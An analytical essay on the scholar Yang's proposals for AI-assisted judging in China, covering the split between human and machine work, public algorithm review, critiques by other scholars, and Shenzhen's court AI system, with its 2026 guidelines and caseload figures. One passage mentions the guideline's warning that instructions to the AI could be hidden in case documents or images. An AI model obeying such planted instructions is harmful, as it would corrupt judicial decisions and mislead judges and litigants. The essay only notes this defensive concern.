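Yang also hopes that AI will let people take part in trials from anywhere. Software would check the papers they file, answer their questions, confirm their identities by face recognition and transcribe the hearing. It would also draft the judgment quickly enough for the judge to announce it on the spot. At present, witnesses who cannot easily travel often send a written statement, so the other side cannot question them. A video link would solve that problem whether or not a machine drafts the judgment.

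### The "golden section"

Yang calls the division of labour between people and machines a "golden section" (黄金分割), but the article doesn't calculate a ratio. People would handle the emotional side of a case. For example, a judge mediating between divorcing parents has to win them over as well as know the law, and Yang thinks no formula can capture this while AI remains weak.

Yang would also leave fact-finding to people, and gives the example of a signed contract. A program can compare the signature with the person's earlier ones and judge fairly accurately whether it is genuine. But suppose the signature is genuine and the signer claims he was forced to sign, with a recording as proof. The court then has to decide what the recording proves, which depends on the background and on how the conversation relates to the contract. Yang thought machines could not yet do this well.

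Yang calls the problem of the signature "linear" and the problem of coercion "non-linear". By this Yang seems to mean that a program can learn to answer a single yes-or-no question from many similar examples, but struggles to weigh a whole body of evidence. These labels are Yang's own and do not have their mathematical meaning. In mathematics, effects in a linear system add up and grow in proportion to their causes, and a neural network that recognises handwriting is not linear.

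Once a judge has settled the facts, a machine would find the relevant legal rules and work out a result from how courts decided similar cases. Yang considers this step closer to "linear" logic, but admits that the machine will have trouble with new kinds of dispute, which have no past judgments to learn from, and with changes in the law. A program trained on old copyright judgments, for instance, would have data only on damages awarded under the old, lower limit.

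The laboratory's results do not support this division very well, because they compare types of case, while Yang divides judging by stage. Difficulty with facts could explain the program's poor results on homicide, since motives and relationships are facts, but the program did better on traffic cases, which also have disputed facts. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, draws the limit by type of case, which fits Yang's trials better than Yang's own division does. Shuai finds that AI has trouble with complex cases, cases that attract public attention and new kinds of hard case.

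The coerced signature also shows how hard it is to separate fact from law. Suppose both sides agree that one of them said, "Sign, or I'll tell your employer about your debts." Someone still has to decide whether this threat counts as coercion. That is a question of law, so under Yang's division it would go to the machine, even though it calls for the same feel for circumstances that Yang reserves for people. Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, has a similar worry about hard cases, where AI can promote formal justice but will hardly achieve substantive justice. A machine might treat the threat like other threats in its data and still reach an unfair result for this signer.

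Yang expects machines to take over more fact-finding as algorithms improve, but a person would still be the judge, with the machine as an adviser. According to Yang, a judge who agrees with the machine will feel more confident and decide faster. One who disagrees will think again and may still overrule it, while an inexperienced judge will often follow it.

The extra confidence may be misplaced because the machine, like Yang's model for calculating damages, has learned from earlier judges and may repeat their mistakes.

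### Algorithm review

People in a lawsuit cannot argue against a machine's advice if they don't know how the machine reached it. Manufacturers usually keep their algorithms secret, a problem Yang calls the "algorithmic black hole". Yang proposes algorithm review, a procedure for disclosing, examining and correcting the algorithms that courts use.

Yang would require a court's supplier to disclose everything about its algorithm, including the formulas, the code and the ideas behind the design. This information would have to be easily available to anyone online from the day the court began using the system, rather than only after a complaint, because Yang wants the public to be able to raise doubts from the start.

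A specialist body, which China did not yet have, would then examine any algorithm that someone challenged. Both the parties to a case and members of the public could request a review, under different conditions and time limits. The body would check that the data and results were true, that the algorithm obeyed the law, and that it did not discriminate by age, sex, ethnicity, education or household registration (the official record of where a person belongs).

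If the algorithm failed, the court could have to correct it or stop using it, but that alone would not overturn an earlier judgment. Suppose a court orders a migrant worker to pay for a road accident, and the reviewers later find that the program rated people with rural registration as less credible. The worker would also have to persuade the reviewers that this fault caused the result. If they agreed, their finding would have an important influence on his attempt to cancel the judgment, but Yang does not say that it would decide the outcome.

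Some requirement of this kind is sensible, because otherwise one small error could reopen thousands of cases. But it is hard for the worker to meet, because a human judge also considered his case and the worker cannot easily prove what that judge would have done without the program's advice. It would be fairer to presume that the discrimination affected the decision and let the other side show that it did not. Yang does not discuss who should have to prove the link.

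In the same article, Yang points out that most people could not understand the mathematics and code even if the manufacturer disclosed them. Yang answers that people can hire experts, but this does not much help a migrant worker who cannot afford one. A neural network's code describes how the program learns and calculates, but the network's answer in a particular case also depends on a huge quantity of numbers learned from data. An expert could have all of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the worker lost.

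The specialist body is the more promising part of the plan, because it could test for discrimination without understanding every calculation. It could give the program the same accident many times, change only the driver's registration, and compare the answers. If rural drivers lost more often on identical facts, anyone could understand that finding. Researchers have begun to study the fairness of such systems, and *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models in the role of judge.

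Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, gives a reason besides secrecy to supervise manufacturers. Technology companies build and maintain the systems, but Zheng argues that they also in effect control the programs and take part in judging. Zheng wants to limit their role and set technical standards and data security duties for them. Such standards would apply before a program was used in its first case, whereas Yang's review mostly depends on somebody challenging the algorithm.

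### Does judging need AI at all?

Liu Yanhong's 2019 criticism of AI law scholarship does not mention Yang, but it discusses many of the same topics and raises a more basic doubt. Liu Yanhong saw the AI then in courts as just a convenient tool. Replacing a clerk's typing with speech recognition is no more revolutionary than replacing handwriting with typing, and programs that search old cases or help make sentencing consistent go only a little further. Liu Yanhong thinks scholars should first discuss why courts need AI. People who distrust the whims of human judges have just as much reason to distrust software, since its makers may have built in their own prejudices or commercial interests, and a victim of this bias would find it harder to get redress.

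Yang shares the worry about hidden bias, and algorithm review is an attempt to provide redress. Yang also argues that courts need AI because of the number of cases, but this is a better argument for quick transcription and drafting than for letting a machine apply the law. Liu Yanhong's comparison with typing is no longer convincing because, unlike a keyboard, a program that writes the reasons for a judgment affects the judgment's content.

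Liu Yanhong also calls copyright in AI-generated content a false problem, because a program creates without feeling or thought and existing law can deal with the results. The lawsuits over such works show that the problem is real, but the courts have focused on the human contribution, which suggests that Liu Yanhong was largely right about existing law.

### What Chinese courts do now

Shenzhen's courts began using an AI system in all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. The system now covers more than 90% of case types, according to a white paper that the *Southern Metropolis Daily* describes in *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026). By the end of August 2026, it had helped read the files in 609,000 cases and draft 678,000 documents.

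Before a hearing, the system picks out names, dates, sums of money and evidence from the file, lists the points in dispute and drafts an outline for the judge. Afterwards, the judge decides the facts, the law and the result, and the system drafts a judgment from those decisions. In *How do judges use large language models*, Liu and Li (2025) describe the same order, in which judges make an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons.

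This arrangement does not follow Yang's division, which mainly gave the facts to people and the application of the law to machines. In practice, the machine prepares and writes at both stages, including a good deal of work on the facts, and the judge decides at both.

This order protects the judge's power, but the judge may never notice that a decision is bad. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that they cannot justify the result they had in mind, but a language model can write fluent reasons even for a bad decision.

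Under the Supreme People's Court's Opinions of December 2022, judges must make the decisions. AI may not replace them, however advanced it becomes, and its output is only for reference. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports.

In May 2026, Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published a more detailed guideline on AI agents, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*. It requires judges to decide explicitly which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and what the result should be. It also requires developers to block requests for a suggested judgment or a "one-click" conclusion. These rules would exclude Yang's machine even as an adviser if it went straight from settled facts to a result.

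Yang drew the boundary according to what machines could do, and so expected it to move. The official boundary depends on who must answer for the judgment, so better technology does not change it. At a consultation held by the Supreme People's Court in November 2026, one participant praised large models for their reasoning and grasp of complex language. According to the court's account, the meeting still agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them and improving quality and efficiency (*法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效*). Yang's belief that people will accept only human judges supports this fixed boundary better than it supports the golden section.

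Shenzhen's system eases one of the difficulties Yang identified. It can look up the law in an authoritative database and cite the source of a rule, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned from old judgments. New kinds of dispute are harder because a database of existing law may not cover them.

The safeguards in Shenzhen are mostly internal. The system runs on a network disconnected from the internet and keeps records of its analysis and the judge's decisions, and a safety officer can veto changes or uses that seem dangerous. Yang wanted outsiders to be able to demand a review. According to the Shenzhen guideline, someone could hide instructions to the AI in a document or image that becomes part of the case. Fully disclosing the system's code and design would make this easier, a risk Yang did not consider. Giving independent reviewers access without publishing everything would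 reduce that risk.

The national system is still at the trial stage. The Supreme People's Court has added Shenzhen's functions to its national platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing them by September 2026, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). The Supreme People's Court is also drafting new opinions on AI-assisted judging. One proposal at the November consultation was to run ethics tests on systems before use, monitor them while they run and evaluate them afterwards. That would be closer to Yang's review, particularly if the evaluators were independent of the courts.

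Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Zheng (2026) reports that this was 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent cases back fell by 65%. These figures are encouraging for Yang's hope that courts could become faster without becoming less fair. But the white paper also credits better management, more specialised courts and efforts to motivate staff, so it is unclear from these figures how much the AI contributed.

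A judge with 744 cases a year has to handle about three every working day, which leaves little time to check the AI's summary against the file. If the summary omits an important message, the judge may decide the facts without seeing the message. Caixin reports that Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, therefore wants judges to read the details of cases themselves. Training is also important if Yang is right that inexperienced judges will tend to follow the machine. However, *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's justice system, describes training in these tools as neither mandatory nor systematic.
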